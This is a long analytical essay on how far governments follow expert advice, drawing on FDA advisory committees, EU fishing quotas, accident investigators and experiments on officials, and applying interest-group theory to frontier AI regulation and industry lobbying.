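The FDA had a case for approving Aduhelm. Patients had few other options, and the agency published a detailed reply to the committee's objections, which it rarely does when it overrules a negative vote. In September 2022 Biogen and its partner Eisai announced that lecanemab, another drug that reduces amyloid, had slowed patients' decline in a trial of 1,795 people. That result gives some support to the FDA's use of amyloid reduction as a measure, but it doesn't show that Aduhelm worked.

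Few patients received the drug. Several large hospitals and insurers refused to provide or cover it, and Biogen earned only $3 million from it in 2021, although the starting price was $56,000 a year per patient. In April 2022 Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, decided to pay for it only in approved studies. Within weeks, Biogen shut down most of its sales operation for the drug. The FDA had approved the drug against its advisers' advice, but the organisations that would have had to pay for it largely shared the advisers' doubts.

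### Why agreement is not influence

An agreement rate of 88% can include decisions the FDA would have made without its advisers. Suppose that a committee and an agency each approve 75% of drugs and decide independently. Both will approve 0.75 × 0.75 = 56.25% of drugs and both will reject 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25%, so they will agree 62.5% of the time by chance.

The real figures are close to those in this example. In the Daval sample, committees backed 71% of new drugs and the FDA eventually approved 78%, so chance alone would produce agreement in about 62% of cases, but the two agreed in 88%. The votes and decisions are clearly related, but this doesn't prove that the votes influenced the decisions, because the advisers and the agency read the same trial data and will both favor a drug that plainly works.

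Daval and colleagues offer three explanations for the high agreement. The advisers may persuade the agency, they may be good at predicting what it was going to do anyway, or the agency may set up the committee to get the answer it wants. The FDA could do the last of these, since it writes the questions and can appoint temporary members for a single meeting. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that half of the voters at 88 meetings were temporary. The majority view of the temporary members matched the FDA's action 87.5% of the time, compared with 80.7% for permanent members. That gap could easily be due to chance, so it is weak evidence that the FDA was packing its committees.

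To measure influence properly, we would need to know what the agency intended to do before it heard the advice. The congressional investigation provides rare evidence of this for Aduhelm. The FDA kept considering ordinary approval for five months after the committee's vote, and senior officials said it changed course only after the internal council's feedback. The outside experts seem to have had little direct effect even on that change. In other cases, advisers may have more influence than the figures suggest. A company that expects a hostile committee may run a better trial first and then win the vote easily, and the figures would not capture the committee's effect on the trial.

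The FDA also chooses which cases to refer to its advisory committees. Committees had reviewed 59% of the new drugs it approved in 2011, but 6% of those it approved in 2021, according to research in *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased* (Craven, 2022). The agreement rate understates how often the FDA would agree with outside experts if it refers only the hardest cases, and overstates this if it avoids committees that it expects to object. The researchers want the FDA to publish its criteria for referral, which would help show whether either is happening.

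### Changing the advisers, or not asking them

The prescription drug committees met 50 times in 2012 and only 18 times in 2021, so the decline began well before the second Trump administration. It then became much steeper, with FDA committees of all kinds meeting 38 times in 2024 and 14 times in 2025 (Lawrence, 2026, *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings*). George Tidmarsh, who ran the agency's drug centre for part of 2025, said that meetings on individual drugs were redundant and "a tremendous amount of work" (KFF Health News, *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*). Some staff had also felt that the agency sometimes held unnecessary meetings, for example for political cover. Two of the researchers in the Daval study, however, argue that the law requires the FDA to keep convening committees at regular intervals (RAPS, *Experts argue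 recent FDA expert panels may violate*).

In 2025 the FDA also disagreed more often with the few advisory committees it convened, though they held only seven votes, too few to establish a trend. It went against three of the seven, compared with 16% of votes in the previous five years, according to an investment bank's figures in BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. In 2022 it followed every recommendation, according to a consultancy's count in Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions*.

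The fall in the number of meetings probably matters more, but an agreement rate can't show it because it counts only votes that took place. The rate also leaves out meetings held without a vote. Robert Califf, the FDA commissioner under President Biden, wanted fewer meetings to end with a vote. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees* argues for keeping votes because they give the agency a clear official position from the committee.

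FDA drug committees started meeting again in April 2026. *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (Fidler, 2026) reports that three months later, a panel narrowly backed wider use of four peptides, a class of drug popular with allies of Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., despite little evidence that they were safe or effective. If the FDA follows that vote, it will count as agreeing with its advisers, even though a narrow vote on little evidence is hardly an expert consensus.

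A government can also produce agreement by replacing its advisers, as Kennedy did with the CDC's vaccine committee in June 2025. That December, the new committee voted to stop recommending a hepatitis B vaccine at birth for every baby, and to leave the choice to parents and doctors when the mother tests negative. The CDC adopted the change. Earlier committees had long recommended the dose for newborns in general, so replacing the members effectively overrode their advice, though a simple tally would count this as a case of advice followed. The same could happen with FDA committees. Three agency officials told Lawrence that the White House now has to approve new members, a job that career staff used to do.

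### Fishing quotas

European fisheries ministers override their scientists much more openly. Each year the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea, an intergovernmental scientific body, advises on how much fishing boats can safely take from each stock. The European Commission proposes limits, and ministers from the member states negotiate the final numbers. *Landing the Blame* (Carpenter et al., 2016) compared the limits with the advice for 2001 to 2015. Ministers set about seven in ten limits above the advice, and on average they allowed 20% more fish than the scientists recommended. The excess shrank over the period, and a 2013 reform of EU fisheries law set 2020 as the final deadline for fishing all stocks at sustainable rates.

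These figures are not directly comparable with the FDA's. The FDA either approves a drug or does not, whereas a minister who sets a limit 2% above the advice has exceeded it but mostly followed it. The scientists also publish a single agreed figure, so outsiders cannot tell whether they were nearly unanimous.

Ministers have one serious argument for departing from scientific advice. Scientists usually advise on one stock at a time, but nets catch several species together. If the recommended catch for cod is zero, following that advice strictly could also close the haddock fishery, even when haddock are plentiful. A minister can accept the scientists' assessment of cod and still decide that the closure would cost too much.

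### Accident investigators

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes, train collisions and other transport accidents. It can't make rules, so it sends recommendations to whoever could prevent the next accident, such as the Federal Aviation Administration or a manufacturer. The board has long reported that more than 80% of its recommendations are accepted. That is similar to the FDA's figure, although the board is always asking someone to do something new.

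When the National Transportation Safety Board makes a recommendation to the US transportation secretary, the law requires the secretary to reply in writing within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. The board then judges whether the response is acceptable and publishes the result.

The board's acceptance rate is an imperfect measure because the board itself decides whether its recommendations have been accepted, and acceptance can take decades. After a fatal train collision in Connecticut in 1969, the board began asking for systems that stop trains automatically. Congress required them on major lines in 2008, after a crash in California killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing them in 2020.

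### Research that nobody asked for

Most expert findings reach governments as published research, without a vote or formal recommendation. *Partisan Disparities in the Use of Science in Policy* (Alexander Furnas, Timothy LaPira and Dashun Wang, 2025) traced which studies US congressional committees and think tanks cited. Committees under Democratic control were nearly twice as likely to cite research as those under Republican control, and the gap between left-leaning and right-leaning think tanks was even larger. The two sides also cited very few of the same papers.

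A citation is even weaker evidence of influence than a matching vote, since staff can look for a study after the politicians have made up their minds. Still, the small overlap is a problem for anyone who hopes that a consensus will persuade politicians on its own. If each party reads different papers, they may not even agree that there is a consensus.

### What the procedures have in common

The procedures differ in how precise the question is, whether someone in particular has to decide, and whether that person has to respond.

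| Advice | Question | Who decides | What they must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA drug committee | Should this drug go on sale? | The FDA | Decide on the company's application, but not answer the committee |
| Fisheries science | How much of this stock can boats catch? | National ministers, jointly | Set a limit |
| Accident investigation | Should this body make this change? | The body that receives the recommendation | Reply within 90 days, if it is the transportation secretary |
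| Published research | None in particular | Whoever reads it | Nothing |

When experts are asked a precise question, it is easy to see when a government overrides their advice, and a duty to reply makes it harder for the government to ignore the advice quietly. An open letter about AI usually doesn't answer a precise question or require a reply. But we can't tell from these cases how much each feature matters, because the decisions differ in so many other ways.

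One of those differences is what happens if the government does nothing. A new drug stays off the market until the FDA approves it, so the agency can follow a vote against approval by waiting, but to follow a safety vote it has to act against a product that people already use. Zhang suggested to BioWorld that the FDA tends to avoid new actions, perhaps to protect its credibility. That would explain why it followed so few of the safety votes in her sample. Most warnings about AI are more like the safety votes, since companies are already selling their models and a government would have to take new action to restrain them.

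Good procedure is not enough to make governments follow expert advice, however. Fisheries ministers must decide a precise question, but the catch limits they set still exceeded the advice most of the time, partly because lower limits immediately cost well-organised fishing fleets money.

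## Do officials change their minds when shown expert findings?

Officials tend to move towards expert findings, but usually only a little, and the evidence comes mostly from subjects that few voters follow. Unlike records of how often governments follow advice, experiments can distinguish influence from mere agreement. If researchers show a finding to a random half of a group of officials, the two halves should otherwise be much alike, so a clear difference in what they do next is probably the effect of the finding. However, most of these experiments measure survey answers or clicks on a link, which are very different from issuing a binding rule.

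### What officials say in surveys

Lee (2021), in *Do Policymakers Listen To Experts?*, surveyed 690 American officials, from township board members to state legislators and their staff. Some of them read one sentence about what experts at several universities had concluded on an issue: that needle exchanges do not increase drug use, that genetically modified food is safe to eat, or that rent control does not increase the overall supply of affordable housing. The officials then guessed how many of the relevant experts held that view, and rated their own support for needle exchanges, a ban on genetically modified food, or rent control.

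Reading the sentence moved officials' policy views towards the experts' finding by 8% of the scale's length on genetically modified food and 9% on rent control, or about half a point on a seven-point scale. The 4% shift on needle exchanges could easily be due to chance.

Lee later showed the same sentence to the officials who had not seen it and asked them again. Their estimates of expert opinion moved by 11% to 16% of the scale, but their own policy views moved by only 3% to 6%. The smaller shift isn't necessarily stubbornness, because a county commissioner, for example, can accept that needle exchanges do not increase drug use and still not want to spend the county's money on one.

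Lee expected that officials might engage in motivated reasoning, judging evidence by whether it suits what they already believe, but found that they moved towards the evidence whether or not it suited their party. However, on rent control, the sentence raised the share of officials who sided with the experts by 21 percentage points among Republicans and by only about 5 among Democrats, who are more likely to favour the policy. Lee accepts that this points to some partisan bias alongside a wish to be accurate.

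Hicks, Bondi and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*, reran Lee's code on his data and got nearly identical results. This makes a serious calculation error unlikely. But they surveyed nobody new, so we still don't know whether a different group of officials would respond the same way.

In Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?*, Daniel Bergan of Michigan State University and his colleagues describe an experiment in which they varied the quality of evidence shown to 232 elected local officials, including mayors and school board members. Each official read evidence on two of four policies: stand-your-ground laws and a crime-reduction strategy called focused deterrence, which conservatives tend to favour, and cash assistance and rent control, which liberals tend to favour. The strong evidence came from several studies with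 large samples, while the weak evidence came from one small study or an anecdote, such as a news story about a cash programme in Birmingham, Alabama.

Strong evidence raised support by about one point on a seven-point scale, and weak evidence barely changed it. The effect of strong evidence was roughly double the largest Lee found, perhaps because these officials read about actual research instead of one sentence on what experts think. Ideology still mattered in some cases, as conservatives found the evidence on cash assistance less convincing even when it was strong.

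Both experiments tested support for rent control, and officials moved in opposite directions. Support fell when Lee told them that economists had found no gain in affordable housing, and rose by more than a point when Bergan and colleagues showed them favourable research. Both sets of research could be right, since rent control might help existing tenants without adding any affordable homes. But the results suggest that whoever selects the evidence can sway officials. A lobbyist with a few good studies might be as persuasive as a national academy, at least until officials learn what most of the field thinks.

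Neither experiment tested whether the share of experts who agree matters. Lee's sentence mentioned experts from several universities but didn't give the share who agreed. His results therefore show that officials respond to expert findings, but not that they respond more when experts are nearly unanimous.

### Bills and Wikipedia pages

Zelizer (2018), in *Legislating while Learning*, got closer to real decisions by working as an intern for a state legislature's veterans' affairs caucus. He met 76 legislators one at a time and briefed each on four bills picked at random from a list of 16. They discussed a short report on what each bill would change and cost. Zelizer could then compare how the same legislator treated bills with and without a briefing.

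The legislators cosponsored (publicly added their names to) 13.5% of the bills Zelizer had briefed them on and 8.1% of the others. The briefings worked mainly on legislators who often backed the same sponsor's other bills. When he combined this experiment with a repeat the following year, he found that briefing one legislator influenced an unbriefed officemate nearly 80% as much as a direct briefing would have.

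One of the 16 bills contained a serious drafting error, and Zelizer's briefings were critical of it. The sponsor fixed the error before the vote, but about 76% of the briefed legislators voted for the bill, compared with about 93% of the unbriefed ones. Zelizer warns against relying on a single bill that he singled out afterwards. Still, this is the closest any of these experiments comes to showing that a technical warning changed votes, and some legislators apparently stayed wary after the error was fixed.

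*Ideological Alignment and Evidence-Based Policy Adoption* (García-Hombrados, Jansen and colleagues, 2024) tracked whether local governments carried out a policy that was almost free and had no obvious political slant. The policy was to add photographs and details of local festivals to a town's Wikipedia page, which an earlier trial in Spain had found increased overnight stays by 9%. The researchers randomly divided 5,678 Spanish municipalities into six groups. Two groups heard about the trial from a think tank or newspaper that shared the local government's politics, and two from one on the opposite side. A fifth heard from a professor at the London School of Economics, and the sixth heard nothing. The researchers then monitored the Wikipedia pages for seven months.

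Towns that received a message from a think tank on their own side were over 65% more likely to make the edits than towns that received no message. A message from the other side had no detectable effect. The professor's message had nearly half the effect of the message from the think tank on their own side, but the estimate is too uncertain to distinguish it from either that think tank's effect or no effect.

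Officials opened the full documents equally often no matter who had sent them, so they weren't simply ignoring their opponents. The researchers also surveyed officials about a different policy, which the officials had reason to think was beneficial, and told them about research that found it harmful. Officials believed this finding as readily from a neutral institution as from a friendly one, and much less readily from an opposing one. Neutral experts may therefore persuade officials without getting them to act, although the evidence that they don't prompt action is weak.

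Jonas Hjort and colleagues found that information alone could change policy in Brazil. Mayors who learned that reminder letters to taxpayers worked became more likely to send them. This is encouraging, but reminder letters are an uncontroversial policy.

### Emails about climate change and AI

In April 2021, Oxford Net Zero, a research programme at the University of Oxford, invited local politicians in six countries to a webinar on cutting carbon emissions. In a study titled *What Drives Politicians to Act on Climate?*, Pereira, Perez and colleagues arranged for some officials to receive the invitation from a climate scientist and others from a local councillor. They then compared the responses of the 5,298 officials who opened the email.

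In the five European countries, officials were 2.3 percentage points more likely to click a link when the scientist had invited them. In the United States they were 4.2 points less likely, though that difference could be due to chance. The drop was much larger among Republicans, at 14.7 points, but this comes from an exploratory analysis of officials who had run on partisan ballots. After the webinar, 19 days after the first email, Oxford Net Zero sent everyone a link to a United Nations campaign where they could pledge to reach net-zero emissions. By then, it made no difference who had sent the invitation.

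Some invitations to American and British officials also contained figures on local support for climate action. American officials who saw the figures showed more interest where support was high, but those who didn't see them showed no such pattern. The figures had no clear effect in Britain. American officials, at least, paid attention to whether their voters shared the experts' concern.

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, tested similar emails about AI policy. In late 2021, they and an AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices and invited them to a webinar. Some offices received expert information with a fact sheet. Others received a story, such as that of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error. The control email only described the think tank. Schiff and Schiff counted an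 office as engaged if someone clicked on the material, clicked to register for the webinar or attended it.

Compared with the control email, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories by 34%. These are relative increases, so if a hypothetical 5% of offices had engaged with the control email, expert information would have raised that to 6.4% and a story to 6.7%. Schiff and Schiff conclude that the two approaches worked equally well. Emails about ethics drew as much interest as emails about economic competition.

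Legislators in states with less experience of AI policy engaged more with the expert information. This fits Haas's argument that politicians turn to experts when an issue is new and they are unsure where their interests lie. But the same legislators were also more interested in the stories, so they may have wanted help of any kind, not expert information in particular.

A click shows only that someone in the office noticed the subject, not whether the legislator agreed. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021), in *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, found that stories could reduce state legislators' support for childcare policies. An advocate who chooses the email with the most clicks might therefore choose one that reduces support for the policy.

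The AI result may also no longer hold. Schiff and Schiff sent their emails about a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few legislators had a public position on AI to defend. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2025) examines how American policymaking on AI, which at first appeared bipartisan, became divided. If AI becomes a partisan issue, as climate change did, an expert's name on an email could start to put off legislators from one party.

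### What officials look for in a study

Other survey experiments have found more bias than Lee did. García-Hombrados and colleagues cite two, one by Martin Baekgaard and colleagues and one by Julian Christensen and Donald Moynihan, in which policymakers were more inclined than the public to reject evidence that contradicted their beliefs, and resisted attempts to correct this bias. The difference may be partly because Lee gave officials a ready-made conclusion, whereas Baekgaard's politicians had to interpret the information themselves, which left more room to read it in line with their beliefs.

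*What policymakers want* (Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos, 2026) investigated which features of a study influence officials. In November 2025, 1,713 people working in American local government compared pairs of imaginary programmes for reducing evictions, youth crime or staff burnout, and chose which, if either, they would recommend. A table described each programme by 15 features, such as its cost and the size of its effect, and the researchers varied these at random.

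| Change in the description | Change in the chance of a recommendation |
|---|---|
| A large effect instead of none | +28 percentage points |
| Favourable instead of unfavourable politics | +8.9 |
| Low instead of high cost | +5.7 |
| Fits existing processes instead of needing new ones | +5.4 |
| A statistically significant result instead of an insignificant one | +4.2 |
| 5,000 people in the study instead of 20 | +3.2 |
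| A randomised experiment instead of a focus group | +2.2 (could be chance) |

The participants gave far more weight to how well a programme was supposed to work than to the evidence behind that claim. They even rated studies that reported large effects as more trustworthy than otherwise identical ones. Practical matters came next. Spohn and colleagues note that earlier work, including some by Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville, also suggests that factors such as local relevance can matter as much to policymakers as rigour does. Researchers usually leave out such information. Spohn and colleagues used a language model to analyse nearly 16,000 research documents and found that fewer than 12% mentioned the political context and about 30% gave costs.

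This seems to conflict with Bergan's finding that weak evidence barely changes officials' views, possibly because Bergan's participants read a single message about each policy, while Spohn's had to read a table of 15 features for each of two programmes and may have skipped to the result. Bergan's participants were also all elected, whereas only 2.5% of Spohn's were, and most of the rest were lower-level managers or frontline staff.

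If officials judge warnings as they judge programmes, they might give more weight to the size of a predicted AI catastrophe than to the thin evidence for it. They would also want to know what a rule would cost and who would run it, but AI experts agree much less about remedies than about the need for research. This is a guess, because participants in Spohn's experiment did not judge warnings.

### Why the results conflict

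Differences in what the officials had to do explain some of the disagreement between these experiments. Effects seem to shrink as the action gets more demanding. A survey answer is private and commits the official to nothing. In Lee's experiment, officials changed their beliefs about experts more than their own policy views, and in Pereira's, the scientist's advantage had disappeared by the time a pledge came up. Zelizer's briefings are a partial exception, since cosponsoring is public and the increase was large compared with the starting rate. But he also sat down with each legislator and explained the bill, which is far more than sending an email.

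Legislators also had few people other than Zelizer to ask about these bills, since none of the state's 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans. Hardly anyone stood to lose if legislators took his information seriously, and only one of the six bills that reached a vote received any votes against it. Zelizer doubts that a one-page report would change a US senator's mind about Obamacare, and Bergan and colleagues concede something similar about high-profile debates such as the one over vaccines.

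None of these experiments included an organised opponent with its own experts. Lee told officials that some people disagreed with each policy, but a sentence like that is much weaker opposition than a lobbying campaign. Spohn's results suggest that real opposition would matter, because participants became less willing to recommend a programme just from reading about negative media attention in a fictional city.

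Researchers have good reason to avoid contested decisions, because an experiment that swings a close vote changes the law for people who never agreed to take part. Zelizer chose broadly supported bills partly to avoid this, and Pereira and colleagues kept their emails brief for similar reasons. The evidence is therefore likely to remain weighted towards less contested decisions.

The surveys also rely on volunteers, who may think more highly of research than their colleagues do. Only 0.7% of the people Spohn and colleagues emailed took part, and over 70% of the participants were Democrats or leaned Democratic. The township and municipal officials in Lee's sample came from places with a median population of about 25,000, compared with about 3,500 for all such places on his contact list. Lee's results held up when he adjusted for these kinds of differences, but he did not measure interest in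 research, so he could not adjust for it. Zelizer's experiment is stronger on this point because all 76 legislators he approached agreed to a briefing.

### What an experiment on frontier AI would have to measure

A useful experiment on frontier AI would ask officials to judge a specific rule, such as compulsory reporting of serious incidents. "Experts are worried about AI" is too vague a claim to test, since agreement varies so much between hazards and between remedies. The researchers would tell every official what experts had concluded about the rule, and tell a random half what share of experts agreed. The difference between the two halves' judgments would be the effect of the consensus itself, and the researchers would not have to invent a figure.

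Some officials should also hear the case against the rule, with evidence that an AI company or trade association has used. Companies lobby legislators, so an expert view that persuades people only when nobody answers it won't be much use in a legislature. Comparing these officials with those who hear only the expert view would show how much of its effect remains when officials also hear the opposing case.

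Researchers should measure whether officials take a public, politically risky action months later, such as cosponsoring a bill or voting for it. They should also collect clicks and survey answers, which would show at what stage a warning stops influencing officials. If officials came to believe the experts but did not back the bill, clearer explanations of the science would probably not help. Researchers would also need to report the starting rates, so that readers do not mistake a 28% increase for an increase of 28 percentage points.

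Sample size would be a serious obstacle. Suppose researchers brief half of a 100-member chamber on an AI bill that about half the members support. A standard calculation shows that the briefing would have to shift support by about 28 percentage points for the researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. No briefing is likely to shift support that much. Legislators also talk to each other, as Zelizer found, so the unbriefed group would pick up some of the information and the measured effect would shrink.

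One solution is to run the same experiment in many states at once and assign whole offices, or whole legislatures, to receive the briefing. That would work best if several states were considering nearly identical bills. Even then, it would tell us only about ordinary legislators, because the leaders and committee chairs who decide whether a bill reaches a vote in most legislatures are too few to divide into groups. A country has only one head of government at a time, so researchers have to infer the effect of expert warnings on these leaders from what they did in past cases.

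## Who pays and who gains when a government acts on a warning?

The experiments on officials left out organised opponents, who often appear as soon as a warning becomes a proposed rule. Political scientists expect the strongest opposition when a few companies would bear most of the cost and millions of people would each benefit a little. Many proposed rules on frontier AI appear to fit this pattern, but AI money has funded both supporters and opponents.

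### Why five firms can outweigh 330 million people

Suppose experts warn of a hazard and a government proposes a rule to reduce it. The rule would cost five firms $400 million each and bring $10 billion in benefits to 330 million people, or about $30 each. The country's net gain would be $8 billion. Now suppose a campaign could change the rule's chance of passing by ten percentage points. That change would be worth $40 million to each firm and about $3 to each person.

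Together, the citizens have five times as much at stake as the firms, $1 billion against $200 million. But the firms will find it much easier to pay for a campaign. If it costs $20 million, one firm could pay for it alone and still gain. If it costs $100 million, no firm would pay alone, but the five could split the bill, and they would all notice if one of them refused. The citizens could fund the same campaign with about 30 cents each. But collecting 30 cents from someone costs more than 30 cents, and anyone who didn't pay would still benefit from the rule.

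The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that self-interested people in a large group won't organise to pursue a common interest unless someone forces them to contribute or offers them something that only contributors get, such as cheap insurance for members of a professional association. Many scholars had assumed that a common interest was enough. Small groups can often organise without coercion or special rewards, especially if one member gains enough to pay for everything.

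Olson was too pessimistic about large groups, since many people give to causes without getting anything back, and a rich donor can fund a campaign that millions of people would not pay for. But his argument suggests why a stronger expert consensus may achieve little on its own. If new research doubled the expected benefits of the rule, each citizen would have $60 at stake instead of $30, and would still have little reason to spend a day lobbying a senator.

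The sums are different when a warning is about people's lives. US regulators have commonly valued preventing one death at more than $10 million, so a rule that cut everyone's risk of dying by one in 10,000 would be worth over $1,000 per person. People who believed that estimate would probably follow the issue more closely, but they could still leave the campaigning to others, because one person's letter hardly changes the odds that the rule is adopted.

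### What organised groups get

Stigler (1971) asked what organised groups get from governments, and analysed regulation in terms of supply and demand. Industries want things only a government can provide, such as subsidies or laws that keep out competitors, and politicians want votes and money. Stigler took from Olson the idea that a compact group of producers will organise better than consumers, as ProMarket (2021) explains. He concluded that, as a rule, an industry acquires its own regulation and the regulation works mainly for its benefit.

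Scholars now associate this idea with the term "regulatory capture", although Stigler never used the phrase in his article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. Stigler also claimed too much, as a later essay in ProMarket argues. Car makers and power companies, for example, have spent decades fighting pollution limits that they did not acquire for their own benefit.

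In *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976), the economist Sam Peltzman described politicians' calculation in more detail. A politician who favours an industry gains support from it but loses some among consumers, and stops when one more favour would lose as much support as it gained, so neither side gets everything it wants. In the example, the government might pass a weaker rule that costs each firm $100 million instead of $400 million.

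Experts can have more influence in Peltzman's version. If a warning makes voters care more about a hazard, a politician loses more support by favouring the industry, so the rule should become stricter. But the warning has to reach voters, or at least make politicians fear that it will.

### Wilson's four types

The political scientist James Q. Wilson, in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits are concentrated on a few organised groups or spread widely.

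| | Concentrated benefits | Diffuse benefits |
|---|---|---|
| **Concentrated costs** | Interest-group politics: two organised sides fight, as unions and employers do over labour law | Entrepreneurial politics: an organised industry faces an unorganised public, as it did over car safety |
| **Diffuse costs** | Client politics: an organised group gets a favour that few people notice, such as limits on competition between airlines | Majoritarian politics: neither side has much reason to organise, so general opinion counts for more, as with public pensions |

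The invented rule belongs under entrepreneurial politics, as do strict fishing quotas, which burden organised fleets. Many such rules have passed, although Olson's reasoning implies that few would. Wilson attributed this to policy entrepreneurs, such as campaigners or ambitious legislators, who can rouse the public, often with the help of a scandal or disaster. Ralph Nader roused the public with his attacks on American car makers, and Congress passed a car safety law in 1966.

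A policy entrepreneur who wants to alarm the public needs facts that people trust, and experts can supply them. Expert warnings therefore probably matter more in entrepreneurial politics than in client politics, where few people are looking for a reason to object.

### Where AI rules fit

"AI regulation" covers rules that would create very different winners and losers.

| Possible rule | Who would pay | Who would gain | Closest type |
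|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory tests for the most capable models | A few developers | The public | Entrepreneurial |
| Preemption of state AI laws, with no federal rules in their place | People whom the state laws protect | AI companies | Client |
| A ban on AI doing licensed legal work | AI companies, and clients who would pay higher fees | Lawyers | Interest-group |
| A long halt to AI development | Developers, investors and everyone who would have used the products | The public, at home and abroad | Between entrepreneurial and majoritarian |

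Supporters of preemption would dispute the second row. They argue that a patchwork of state laws slows innovation that would benefit everyone, which would make the benefits of preemption diffuse. The type of politics a rule produces depends partly on who people think will gain from it, and both sides spend money trying to influence what people think.

Many organised groups besides AI companies have a stake in AI regulation. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that professions threatened by AI, such as law, medicine and teaching, could try to use a central AI regulator for their own benefit. By late 2023, record labels, sports leagues and AARP, which represents older Americans, were already lobbying on AI, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). More than 500 organisations lobbied on AI in the first half of 2025, according to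 a *Financial Times* count reported in PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC*.

Compulsory testing is the clearest case of entrepreneurial politics in the table, but it fits the category only loosely, partly because the companies that would pay disagree with each other. OpenAI wants only the federal government to regulate AI, while Anthropic wants stricter rules and has supported state laws in New York and California, as the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) describes. The public therefore has an unusual, rich ally among the companies that the rules would bind. But there are limits to how much regulation that ally wants. In the Illinois primaries of March 2026, groups funded by opposite sides of the industry both opposed progressive candidates who wanted relatively heavy regulation, according to the Associated Press' *Cryptocurrency and AI industries tested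 their influence in Illinois* (2026).

Many of the people who would gain also cannot vote in American elections. If American tests prevented a disaster, people in other countries and people not yet born would benefit too. If the invented rule brought another $20 billion in benefits to foreigners, its value to the world would triple, but US senators would win no extra votes. Some of the losers are just as hard to organise. If a test delayed a model that would have helped to find a new drug, the patients who went without the drug would probably never know that they had lost out.

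Some rules could also help the largest companies. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 0.05% of revenue for a company that earns $40 billion, but half of revenue for a start-up that earns $40 million. The large company might welcome such a rule. Peltzman has made a similar point about rules with real safety benefits, as Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) explains. Large drug companies can afford to prove that a drug is safe much more easily than small ones, and many small American banks disappeared after Congress tightened financial rules in 2010. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that hasty AI laws could also favor dominant firms, because lawmakers who don't understand the technology get their expertise from those firms. A legislature can reduce the problem by exempting small developers.

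### Have companies captured AI policy?

In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues count a policy as regulatory capture only if it goes against the public interest and resulted from industry influence. This definition excludes good rules that industry successfully lobbied for and bad rules that officials came up with by themselves.

In January and February 2024, researchers interviewed 17 AI policy experts from government, research and civil society, mostly in the United States. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Most did not think companies had captured US AI policy, but many worried about how much influence companies had. The experts were more afraid of weak rules, or none, than of rules that keep out competitors. Competition came up in only three interviews, and one economist said barriers to entry hardly matter when training a model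 costs a billion dollars, presumably because anyone who can afford that can also afford to comply.

Experts in 15 of the 17 interviews named agenda-setting, or influencing which problems officials discuss, as an important way for companies to influence policy. For example, companies can argue that regulation would hand victory to China. Experts mentioned direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, in 13 interviews, influence over academic research in 10, and donations and gifts in only 4.

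A former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue about technical details, which they know much more about than anyone in Congress. Such arguments could weaken the effect of an expert warning even if officials accept that the hazard exists, because they might then spend a year debating how to measure it.

These interviews are evidence of what informed outsiders believed in early 2024, before AI companies' backers began spending heavily on elections, but they can't establish what the influence achieved. For *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues searched 100 news articles for 27 mechanisms of capture. They found 249 instances and call capture an emergency, but say they did not try to measure its extent. Wei and colleagues' experts named 14 goals for AI regulation, so people who agree about what the companies did may still disagree about whether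 the outcome went against the public interest.

### Lobbying, and the information it carries

Between July and September 2026, Nvidia spent $2.15 million on lobbying the US federal government, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, all records for a single quarter, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). In the same quarter of 2023, the year it first registered to lobby, Anthropic reported spending at least $50,000. The AI companies still spend less than older technology firms such as Google, which regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*.

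These are small sums compared with the $40 million that ten points were worth to each firm in the example. Companies may doubt that any amount of lobbying would gain them ten points, or they may not need to spend much, since a few well-connected people can visit a lot of offices. The companies' filings can't show whether either explanation is right. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) cautions that declared spending doesn't prove that a decision changed, and that a company that lists a bill may support or oppose it.

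Some of the lobbying has aims other than blocking regulation. OpenAI sought antitrust protection for companies that share information with competitors. Companies might need this protection to cooperate on safety, but it could also make other kinds of cooperation easier. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, quoted in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), said the companies were trying to win government support for their industry as much as to deter regulation.

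Lobbyists also bring information that officials need. A regulator who wants to know how long a safety test takes may have to ask a company that runs one. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) analyzed 2,664 public comments on AI submitted to US federal agencies. Among comments of equal length, those from universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as those from businesses. Trade associations cited about 1.7 times as many as businesses and emphasized laws and government documents. If companies lobbied mainly to pass on evidence, we might expect them to cite more of it.

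This counts against the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with evidence in public comments, but a company's most useful information may be its own test results, which need no citation. Companies can also make their case in private meetings, where outsiders can't check their claims.

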